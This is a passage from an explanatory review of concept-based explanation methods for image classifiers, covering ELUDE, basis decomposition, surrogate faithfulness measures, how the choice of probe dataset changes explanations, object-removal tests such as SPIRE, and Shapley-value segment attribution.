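ELUDE has a second stage, which measures how much the classifier uses beyond the listed objects. It keeps the object weights fixed and adds a term based on the classifier's features $f(x)$:

$$\min_{U,V} \sum_i \text{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W_A^\top A(x_i) + V^\top U f(x_i)\big)$$

The matrix $U$ compresses a photograph's features (512 numbers in a ResNet18) into $r$ numbers, and $V$ gives each of these a weight for each answer. Each of the $r$ numbers is a mixture of features, or a direction in the feature space, and has no name. Keeping $r$ small (a "low-rank" remainder) limits how many unnamed numbers the explanation contains.

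The order of the two stages matters. If the objects and the features were fitted together, the best fit could copy the classifier's last layer and give every object a weight of zero. Fitting the objects first attributes to them everything they can predict, including outputs that the classifier actually computes in some other way.

For the 16 groups, four directions raised agreement from 46.2% to over 70%, and eight raised it above 75%, close to the bound. Without any objects, matching the classifier took 32 directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues subtract the 29 objects from the 32 directions and estimate that about three more directions should be needed. This is only a rough guide because a direction can take any value, so it can carry much more information than a yes-or-no label.

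To find out what the directions stand for, they looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values on each. One direction picked out castle-like buildings and another people eating, while others seemed to match shop windows or golf courses. A researcher could add these names to the list of objects and repeat the fit. For the 365 scenes, it took 32 directions to exceed 65% agreement and 64 to exceed 70%, so naming them all would mean looking through many photographs.

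Higher agreement doesn't show that a direction has a meaning. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's concept scores with random mixtures of a network's features, and the model could still reach competitive accuracy. ELUDE's developers reused its directions to explain 14 classifiers that make finer distinctions within the groups, and the directions worked better than random ones. So they summarise something the network uses, though it may not be something we can name.

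### Splitting up the classifier's own weights

An earlier method starts from the classifier's last layer instead of its answers. That layer has a list of weights for each scene, one per feature, and multiplies them by the photograph's features to get the score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split each scene's weights $w_k$ into parts that belong to named concepts and a remainder $r$:

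$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r, \qquad s_j > 0$$

Each $q_j$ is the direction in the feature space that best detects one concept, such as "bed". The method learns these directions from Broden's human-labelled masks, much as TCAV learns its own from example images. It then adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most.

Suppose a network has only two features, its weights for "bedroom" are (4, 3), and the direction for "bed" is (1, 0). Subtracting four times the bed direction from the weights leaves a remainder of (0, 3). A photograph with features (2, 1) gets a score of 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11, of which "bed" contributes 8 and the remainder 3. These contributions always add up to the classifier's score, which ELUDE's object weights alone don't guarantee.

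In one published example, wall contributed 24.8% of the score for a living room, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, while the remainder contributed 40.2%. The remainder averaged 65.9% for a ResNet50 with 660 concepts, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the named concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. (The ELUDE paper mistakenly cites 65.9% as the share explained.) This figure can't be compared directly with ELUDE's 46.2%, because the first is a share of the classifier's score and the second is a share of its answers.

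The names can also be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact. The explanation for a topiary garden included "tail" and "sheep". The direction for "sheep" responds to whatever helps find sheep in Broden's photographs, which may include grass or a rounded, woolly outline. When another network, a VGG16, classified two scenes correctly, "airplane" contributed to "crosswalk" and "sofa" to "market". Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons, but it could equally mean that the directions have the wrong names.

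The 2018 method allows only positive weights, on the grounds that people find "no sink" harder to understand than "bed". ELUDE also allows negative weights, which can change the whole explanation. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the 2018 method with a similar one without this restriction and found that the two generally chose different concepts. For "bedroom", the 2018 method listed headboard, pillow and eiderdown, while the unrestricted one listed grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe.

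### A classifier that is supposed to use attributes

In ELUDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a concept bottleneck model was barely easier to explain using attributes than an ordinary classifier. This is surprising because a bottleneck model for birds first scores attributes, such as bill shape or throat colour, and then computes the species from those scores alone. A surrogate based on the same attributes should be able to reproduce its answers. But with 112 attributes labelled by people, the surrogate reproduced only 29.4% of the answers of a published bottleneck model trained on CUB. It reproduced 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18, which has no attribute layer.

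A shortage of data could be part of the problem, since about 3,500 photographs had to cover 200 species. But with the same photographs, adding eight directions from the model's own attribute scores raised agreement above 80%. The ordinary network needed 32 directions to reach that level. The scores evidently contain information that the yes-or-no labels lack. This fits what Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, that the scores also carry information about the species that the attributes' names don't express, a problem known as information leakage. On average, the surrogate and the model shared only two of their ten most important attributes for a species.

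### Matching every score, not just the top answer

ELUDE's surrogate only has to match the classifier's top class. If the classifier gives a photograph 0.50 for bedroom, 0.40 for hotel room and 0.10 for kitchen, a surrogate that gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 counts as fully correct. But this surrogate ranks kitchen far above hotel room, so an explanation based on it might leave out everything that makes a room look like a hotel room.

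Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose SURF (surrogate faithfulness), a measure that counts such errors. They designed it for methods that discover concepts in a network without labelled images. SURF multiplies each concept's value by the importance that the explanation gives it, adds up the results for each class, and compares these totals with the classifier's outputs for all classes. One of its two metrics is the average error in the raw scores. The other is half the sum of the differences in probability, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible. For the example above, it is (0 + 0.35 + 0.35)/2 = 0.35.

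To test the measure, Kumar and Ahuja used explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They took a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object and used its last layer as a perfect explanation, with a direction and an importance for each class. They first replaced the importances with random numbers, then the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score after each replacement.

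| Explanation | Same top answer | Rank correlation of all scores | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |

With random importances, the top answer was still right 97.5% of the time, probably because one class usually led by so much that rescaling the scores didn't change the winner. The order of the other classes was almost completely lost. Two older measures failed the test. One gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score, because it never used the importances. One version of the other gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one.

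The same gap appeared in real explanations. Of the seven concept-discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested on this network, one called ICE matched the top answer 98.9% of the time but had a probability error of 0.628. The lowest error of any method was 0.195. They did not test ELUDE, so its error on this measure is unknown, but its objective does not reward getting the second choice right. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford, 2025) adds a penalty to the search for concepts for any difference between the classifier's probabilities and those computed from the concepts.

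The choice of target also changes which objects appear in an explanation. In a 2023 study, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted surrogates to the 20 most common scenes in ADE20K, again with human labels. When the surrogate was fitted to match all the scores, the three most important objects for "bedroom" were bed, building (which lowered the score) and pillow. When it was fitted to match only the top answer, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Few people would accept this second list as the reason for the answer "bedroom", although a saucepan might help to rule out a bedroom.

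### Agreement without the right reasons

Even a surrogate that matches every score can rely on different objects than the classifier does. Suppose a classifier outputs "bedroom" based only on whether it detects a pillow. Of 200 photographs, 50 show a bed and a pillow, 4 show only a pillow, 2 show only a bed, and 144 show neither. A surrogate that uses only beds disagrees with the classifier on six photographs and agrees on the other 97%. Fitting would select "pillow" if that label were available and correct, but "bed" gives the best match if "pillow" is missing from the list or the labeller misses ten of the pillows.

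In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that a surrogate can agree with a model on every case and still be misleading, because it can use features correlated with the ones the model uses. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then an explanation of it that mentioned neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules.

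The opposite mistake is to name a feature that the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and the term also fits ELUDE's object weights.

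In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring the bars didn't change the network's answers, which confirmed that it had learned to ignore colour. TCAV nevertheless gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. A surrogate with only colour labels would agree with this network on about 90% of such images, but its explanation would be completely wrong. For a scene classifier, the equivalent test is to remove the object from the photograph.

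Fitting all the objects together helps avoid giving importance to irrelevant objects that are correlated with relevant ones, provided the relevant ones are on the list. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) simulated images for which they knew what each network relied on. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant one, methods that score concepts one at a time gave them at least eight times as much importance as when there was no correlation. Regression on all the concepts together showed no such increase, though it gave irrelevant concepts some importance even without correlation.

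Their own method also includes the true class, so that a concept gets little credit just for predicting the right answer. They tested it on a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a microscope-lens artefact, and added the artefact mainly to photographs of melanoma. Their method gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the network's last two layers, while a standard one-at-a-time method gave it up to 12%. ELUDE's surrogate doesn't include the true scene, so "sky" gets credit whenever it correctly predicts an outdoor scene and the classifier is also correct.

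## How the explanation changes with the labelled images and the list of objects

The many photographs of homes in ADE20K may have affected which scene predictions ELUDE's surrogate could reproduce. Most of the ELUDE team then studied how much the choice of images affects explanations in general. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept one scene classifier fixed and changed the photographs used to explain it. They also measured how hard the named objects are for a network to learn, and how many of them people can keep track of.

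### One classifier, two collections of photographs

The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on Places365. The probe images came either from ADE20K (19,733 photographs) or from Pascal (10,103 photographs, also part of Broden). People had labelled the objects and parts in both. For each collection, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate with an L1 penalty, as in ELUDE's first stage. The most important objects for four of the scenes were:

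| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

A reader who saw only the ADE20K column would probably think the classifier recognises hockey arenas sensibly, while one who saw only the Pascal column might think it was broken.

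Part of the reason is the base rate, the share of photographs that contain an object. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Each surrogate was fitted on 60% of its collection, which included about 730 photographs with dogs for Pascal and about 60 for ADE20K. In ADE20K, a weight for "dog" can improve the prediction for only one photograph in 200, which is rarely enough to offset the penalty.

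Base rates can't be the whole explanation. Chairs are about equally common in the two collections (16.7% in ADE20K and 13.5% in Pascal), but "chair" was among the top objects for a legislative chamber only with ADE20K. The photographs also differ in ways that counting objects doesn't capture. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed and little else, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

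Neither collection is a very good substitute for Places365. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated an upper bound from the classifier's own features, as in ELUDE, and got 75.7% on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. They conclude that ADE20K is closer to what the classifier was trained on. Pascal's figure could also be lower because it has half as many photographs.

### Different names for the same neurons

The names of neurons changed too. Of the 123 neurons that had an IoU above 0.04 for some object with both collections, about half had very different names (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). For example, neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (0.171).

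Perhaps neuron 239 responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation for most neurons, because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both names within one collection. But this check is weak, because IoU is low for any rare object. Suppose a neuron fires on half of every horse and half of every pool table, and all the horses and pool tables are the same size. In a collection with 100 pool tables and 3 horses, its IoU is 0.49 for "pool table" and 0.03 for "horse". With 100 horses and 3 pool tables, the scores swap. The neuron responds equally to both objects, yet it gets a different name from each collection and never scores above 0.04 for both names within one collection.

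The experiment changed the list of names as well as the photographs. For 27 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal name was "bus", "train", "airplane", "pottedplant" or "tvmonitor", and its score with ADE20K was exactly zero. ADE20K uses "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane" instead, so these scores are probably zero because the Pascal names were missing, not because the neurons don't respond to those objects. The neurons' top names still differ, but the zeros make the two sets of results look more different than they are.

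La Rosa and Gilpin provide some evidence about the effect of changing only the list. With human masks, extending ADE20K's list from 150 names to 847 raised the mean IoU in the top activation range from 0.070 to 0.098. The second figure comes from 50 neurons instead of 512, but that doesn't seem to explain the rise, because with Mask2Former, whose names stayed the same, the mean IoU rose only from 0.065 to 0.071.

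### Different directions for the same word

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each collection to learn TCAV's concept activation vectors for 32 reasonably common concepts. They compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average is 0.078 in the text but 0.087 in a table. The 32 published values have a mean of about 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is apparently the median.

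Both figures are very low. The vectors have 512 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in one direction or the other. For "sofa" the similarity was −0.009, even though both vectors found sofas well in their own collection. (A photograph with a sofa outscored one without it 96% of the time in ADE20K and 91% in Pascal.)

A likely reason is that such vectors pick up whatever accompanies the object. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with a ResNet50 and 148 objects from Broden. For "horse", for example, they trained a vector in the usual way and collected photographs without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second vector to distinguish these false positives from other photographs without horses. Across the 148 objects, vectors trained this way, without any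 images of the object, still detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary vectors and 50% for guessing.

The mean similarity between the ordinary vector and the one trained on false alarms was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet". So an ordinary vector for "horse" probably points largely towards grass and hay. If sofas appear with coffee tables in one collection and with sleeping cats in the other, the two vectors for "sofa" could easily differ.

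*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance caused by drawing a different random set falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. With enough random images, the vector barely changes from one random set to another, but ADE20K and Pascal can still lead to different vectors.

There is a similar limit to testing neuron names by resampling. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new samples from the probe images, name the neuron again for each, and keep the names that account for at least 95 of the results. They also calculate how far a score can be from its true value for that kind of image. For an IoU that counts images instead of pixels, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

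$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images in which the neuron fires, the object is present, or both. At 95% confidence, this is 0.04 for 1,000 images and 0.14 for 100, so names based on rare objects can be mostly luck. Resampling can reveal that "horse" depends on a handful of photographs. It can't reveal that Pascal has unusually many horses, because every new sample also comes from Pascal.

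### Objects that are harder to learn than the scene

If a classifier recognises a bathroom by its toilet, it has to detect the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is unlikely when toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms. They therefore consider easily learned concepts necessary, though not sufficient, for a correct explanation.

To measure this, they took features from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear model for each concept with more than ten positive examples. They scored each model by average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall. Precision depends on the base rate $b$:

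$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $t$ is the recall and $f$ is one minus the specificity. If $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 1%, precision is 95% for an object in a fifth of all photographs but only 18% for an object in one out of 365. Normalised average precision removes this dependence on how common the object is by using the same $b$, the fraction of photographs that contain the object, for everything. For the comparison with Places365's scenes, $b$ was 1/365.

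The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, with $b$ set to 1/200, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The researchers also checked the five most important concepts that the 2018 decomposition method gave for each of ten scenes. Here are five of the scenes, with scores in per cent:

| Scene | Concepts easier than the scene | Concepts harder than the scene |
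|---|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3) | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen (33.9) | none | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Art gallery (27.4) | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Indoor store (20.4) | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
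| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9 | ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

The comparison somewhat favours the scene scores, which come from a whole network trained on about 5,000 photographs per scene, while each concept has a linear model trained on sometimes only a dozen examples. Using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference. Some labels may also be wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that CUB's concept labels describe the species, so a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast".

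The argument also has a gap, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. Suppose a network has detectors for five bathroom fixtures. Each fires in 70% of bathrooms and 10% of other rooms, independently of the others. If the network classifies a room as a bathroom when at least three detectors fire, it will recognise 84% of bathrooms and misclassify only 0.9% of other rooms. Bathrooms are then much easier to recognise than any of their fixtures, even though the network uses only the fixture detectors.

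A weaker version of the argument still seems right, which is that sculptures can't be a network's reason for answering "art gallery" if its features contain almost no information about sculptures. But the recommendation to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class is too strict. It would leave "binder" as the only reason for "art gallery" and "shanties" as the only reason for "indoor store". High learnability also isn't evidence that the network uses a concept. Rane and colleagues note that a concept can be readable from a layer even if it is never used there for a prediction.

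### How many concepts people can handle

The methods in the 2022 study used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. To find out how many concepts people can cope with, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts present in it from a list. The screen added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four unnamed scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. One group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

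| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The study used only photographs for which correct ticks would always lead to the classifier's answer, so wrong ticks account for the missing third or so. For the three concept groups, the last column shows the scene that scored highest based on the participants' ticks, not the one they guessed.

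The standard deviations, given after the ±, are large. If they describe differences between participants, the standard error of the gap between 64.8% and 60.0% is nearly 8 points, so the study doesn't establish whether eight concepts are better or worse than examples. The fall in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% is more than twice its standard error and is probably real.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. The recommendation rests mostly on participants' preferences, since participants did the prediction task about equally well with 8, 16 and 32 concepts and none did it with more. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the classifier, 6% chose 64 and 21% chose 32. The other 73% chose 16 or fewer, so a limit of 16 would fit the results about as well. The participants knew little about machine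 learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

More recent studies vary in how many concepts they show. *Clarity* (2026) allowed up to 70 in its human study. In one example, a method that selected 20 concepts got 10 right, while another selected 54 and got 11 right. Bogani and colleagues used only six, citing the 2022 study. Their 342 participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart, some with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right for 80% of the photographs. Participants were right 73% of the time on their own, 79% when they saw the model's answer, and 82% when they also saw its concepts. A fourth group, which could correct the concepts, was right 83% of the time. Neither concept group was significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. When participants who never corrected anything were excluded, the fourth group's accuracy was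 86%, which was significantly better. However, people who make corrections may simply be more careful.

### What an open-vocabulary labeller changes

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the classifier's training images. An open-vocabulary labeller makes this practical because it can label photographs from Places365 itself, preferably ones that the classifier wasn't trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin similarly labelled CUB's photographs for their bird classifier. If the aim is to predict how a classifier will behave on an estate agent's photographs, labelling some of those would be better still.

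Such a labeller could also label ADE20K and Pascal with the same list of names. The 2022 experiment changed both the photographs and the list, so this would show how much of the difference comes from the photographs.

Rare objects remain difficult. An object with a base rate of 0.1% appears in about 1,800 of Places365's training photographs, but a labeller that wrongly reports it in 1% of the others adds about 18,000 false detections.

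The main change for people is that they no longer have to tick the concepts themselves. An explanation of a single photograph can list only the objects that the labeller found and that have a weight, and checking those is quicker than searching for 32 objects.

A better labeller doesn't make toilets any easier for the classifier to detect, and the labeller still finds only the objects on its list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the same limit for concept vectors, which can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for. If a classifier recognises bedrooms partly by their dim light, a list of ten thousand objects will not reveal that.

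## Removing an object from the image to see if the prediction changes

The methods described so far compare photographs that contain an object with photographs that don't, and the two groups usually differ in other ways too. Editing a photograph gets around this, because the comparison is then between two versions of the same picture. The test takes four steps:

1. Collect photographs that contain the object, such as bedrooms with a bed.
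2. Mark where the object is, with a mask or a box.
3. Cover it with a plain colour, or inpaint it, which means having a model fill the gap with plausible background.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and count how often its answer changes.

Let $B$ be the set of photographs, $f(x)$ the classifier's answer for photograph $x$, and $x_{-s}$ the same photograph without the object $s$. The result is the share of photographs in which the answer changes:

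$$R(s) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(x_{-s})\big]$$

This can be very different from a correlation. In the earlier example of a classifier that relies only on pillows, a surrogate that used only beds still agreed with it on 97% of the photographs. But removing only the bed from photographs that show both would never change the answer, so $R$ is 0% for "bed", whereas it is 100% for "pillow".

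### People and tennis rackets

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) built this test into a method called SPIRE. The classifier was a ResNet18 trained to identify which objects are in a COCO photograph. It found 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in those without. Hiding the people in photographs that showed both changed the classifier's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

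SPIRE sorts photographs into four groups: those with both people and a racket, only a racket, only people, or neither. Each edit moves a photograph from one group to another. To remove an object, SPIRE usually covers its bounding box with grey but leaves the other object visible. It can also inpaint the area inside the object's exact outline. To add an object, it cuts one out of another photograph and pastes it in at the same position. The outlines come from COCO's human annotators, so labelling errors have little effect on the results.

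Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects, each with at least 25 training photographs that showed both. In 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Here are five of them:

| Object the classifier looks for | Object hidden | Photographs with the hidden object | Same, among photographs with the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | person | 54% | 99% |
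| Fork | dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% |
| Bird | sheep | 1% | 1% |
| Tie | cat | 4% | 1% |

People are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, so a search for correlations in the training data would have missed that pair. Ties and cats rarely appear together, and the classifier had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies on it. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers on small training sets in which they controlled how often two objects appeared together. For 5 of 13 pairs, the classifier lost little or no accuracy on balanced test photographs, even when the two objects had almost always appeared together in training.

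A high $R$ doesn't mean that something is wrong. A classifier that stops predicting "bedroom" when the bed is removed may be working as it should. The user therefore has to decide which of the 29 patterns are spurious, meaning that they won't hold in other photographs.

### Retraining on edited photographs

SPIRE then tries to remove the unwanted patterns by adding edited photographs to the training data. Suppose there are 200 photographs, half of them with a racket, and 90% of those with people also show a racket. SPIRE adds these copies:

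| Group | Original | Copies with an object hidden | Copies with an object pasted in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| People only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

People no longer help the classifier predict rackets. Grey boxes don't help either, because half of the photographs with a box contain a racket. If SPIRE had hidden only people, every photograph with a grey box would have contained a racket, and the classifier could have learned to use the boxes instead. An earlier method by Shetty and colleagues removes one of the two objects at random. In this example, it would leave rackets in 62% of the photographs with people and 33% of those without.

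In the full COCO collection, only about 3% of photographs contain a racket. At the published rates, 10,000 photographs would include about 297 with both, 3 with only a racket, 5,103 with only people and 4,597 with neither. Here SPIRE makes $\delta$ copies with the people hidden and $\delta$ with the racket hidden, choosing $\delta$ so that rackets are equally common with and without people:

$$\frac{297}{297 + 5103 + \delta} = \frac{3 + \delta}{3 + 4597 + \delta}$$

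The solution is about 252, which means 5.3% of the images in each group contain a racket. In practice, Plumb and colleagues scaled this number down when fewer copies worked better, and retrained only the classifier's last layer.

They measured the results by average precision, weighting the photographs so that the suspect object was equally common with and without the main one. The recall gap is the difference in accuracy between photographs with both objects and photographs with only the main one. For rackets, it was originally 45.4 points.

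| Task | Average precision, balanced | Average precision, original data | Change in recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in COCO (29 pairs) | 46.2 → 47.3 | 64.1 → 63.7 | −14% |
| Runway or street | 48.9 → 83.2 | 95.0 → 92.8 | −82% |
| Malignant or benign skin lesion | 71.0 → 76.4 | 78.3 → 78.8 | −21% |

The improvement on COCO is small, and most of the recall gap remains. It is much larger for runways, where hiding the aeroplanes had changed the answer 50.7% of the time. The skin-lesion classifier had learned to rely on coloured stickers in some of the photographs. Nobody had outlined these, so Plumb and colleagues found them by grouping patches of similar colour, with 86.7% recall and 99.0% precision. Retraining still helped, so the masks don't have to be perfect. (Some of the test photographs for this task were themselves edited, because there were too few malignant lesions with stickers.)

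More recent methods make the extra training images with generative models. *DDB* (2025) edits chosen regions to create combinations that are rare in the data. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the object and repaints the background four times per image. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), people label patches in only a few hundred images, and a second network labels the rest.

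### Sharing a prediction among segments

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains the classifier's prediction for one photograph at a time, whereas SPIRE looks for patterns across many photographs and requires a list of objects to remove. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a predecessor of SAM 3, to divide the image into segments, so no list is needed. It then calculates how much each segment contributes to the classifier's score.

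The contribution is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine starting with everything masked and revealing the objects one at a time in random order. An object's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that object appears:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

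Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ objects and $u(S)$ is the score when only the objects in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the objects in $S$ appear before object $i$.

With only a bed and a pillow, there are four possible pictures. Say the "bedroom" scores are:

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Bed only | 0.80 |
| Pillow only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 |

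The bed adds 0.70 if it appears first and 0.20 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The pillow adds 0.60 if it appears first and 0.10 if it appears second, which gives 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the predictions for the full image and the masked one.

Twenty segments have more than a million combinations. Even when Sun and colleagues sampled only some of them, running the classifier, a ResNet50, on every sample took more than 24 hours per image. They therefore train a small surrogate model for each image. It takes a list of ones and zeros marking which segments are visible, and learns to predict the features that the classifier would compute from the masked image. The classifier's last layer, unchanged, then turns these features into scores. Unlike ELUDE's surrogate, this one only has to match the classifier on masked versions of a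 single image.

The surrogate takes about four minutes per image. A linear surrogate took 36 seconds on ImageNet but gave a worse insertion score (78.1 compared with 81.8). Without the classifier's last layer, the score fell to 50.4.

The insertion score measures how quickly the probability of the class rises as segments appear on a masked image, starting with the most important. A high score is good. The deletion score measures how quickly the probability falls when the segments disappear in the same order, and here a low score is good. Sun and colleagues compared their method with others that used patches of similar colour instead of SAM's segments:

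| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Any Concept | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME (linear surrogate) | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT (traces the score back through the network) | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values by regression) | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

The differences in deletion are too small to mean much. Explain Any Concept scored 23.8 for deletion on ImageNet here but 12.5 in a separate experiment in the same paper, so the set-up seems to matter more than the choice between the best methods. The lead in insertion is larger, but each step may reveal more than a small patch does, because a SAM segment can cover a whole train. Insertion itself is also a problematic measure, as *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that on average 80%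 of an insertion score comes from images very unlike the ones the network was trained on.

SAM doesn't name its segments. The method can highlight the part of the picture that shows a train, but the reader or another model has to identify it as a train. This matters little for one photograph, but it prevents anyone from combining the results for ten thousand, because segment 7 in one picture is unrelated to segment 7 in the next. An open-vocabulary detector that names the segments would solve this, but it would introduce its own errors.

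### When the edit itself changes the answer

When a grey box covers an object, a classifier can respond to the box as well as to the object's absence. When Picard and colleagues replaced entire images with commonly used fills, the networks still confidently predicted a class for most of them. The choice of fill also changed which of more than 15 heatmap methods scored best in deletion tests. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows examples in which deleting or blurring random pixels changes the prediction, although most of the picture is still clearly visible.

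The 63% for tennis rackets could therefore be partly an effect of the boxes. Plumb and colleagues reply that hiding an object changed the answer only 10.0% of the time on average across all the pairs they tested, so boxes alone are unlikely to explain rates above 40%. This is a good argument, but people probably take up more of the picture than the average object. A stricter control would cover a box of the same size elsewhere in the same photograph. The better evidence is that the classifier also misses many more rackets in unedited photographs without people.

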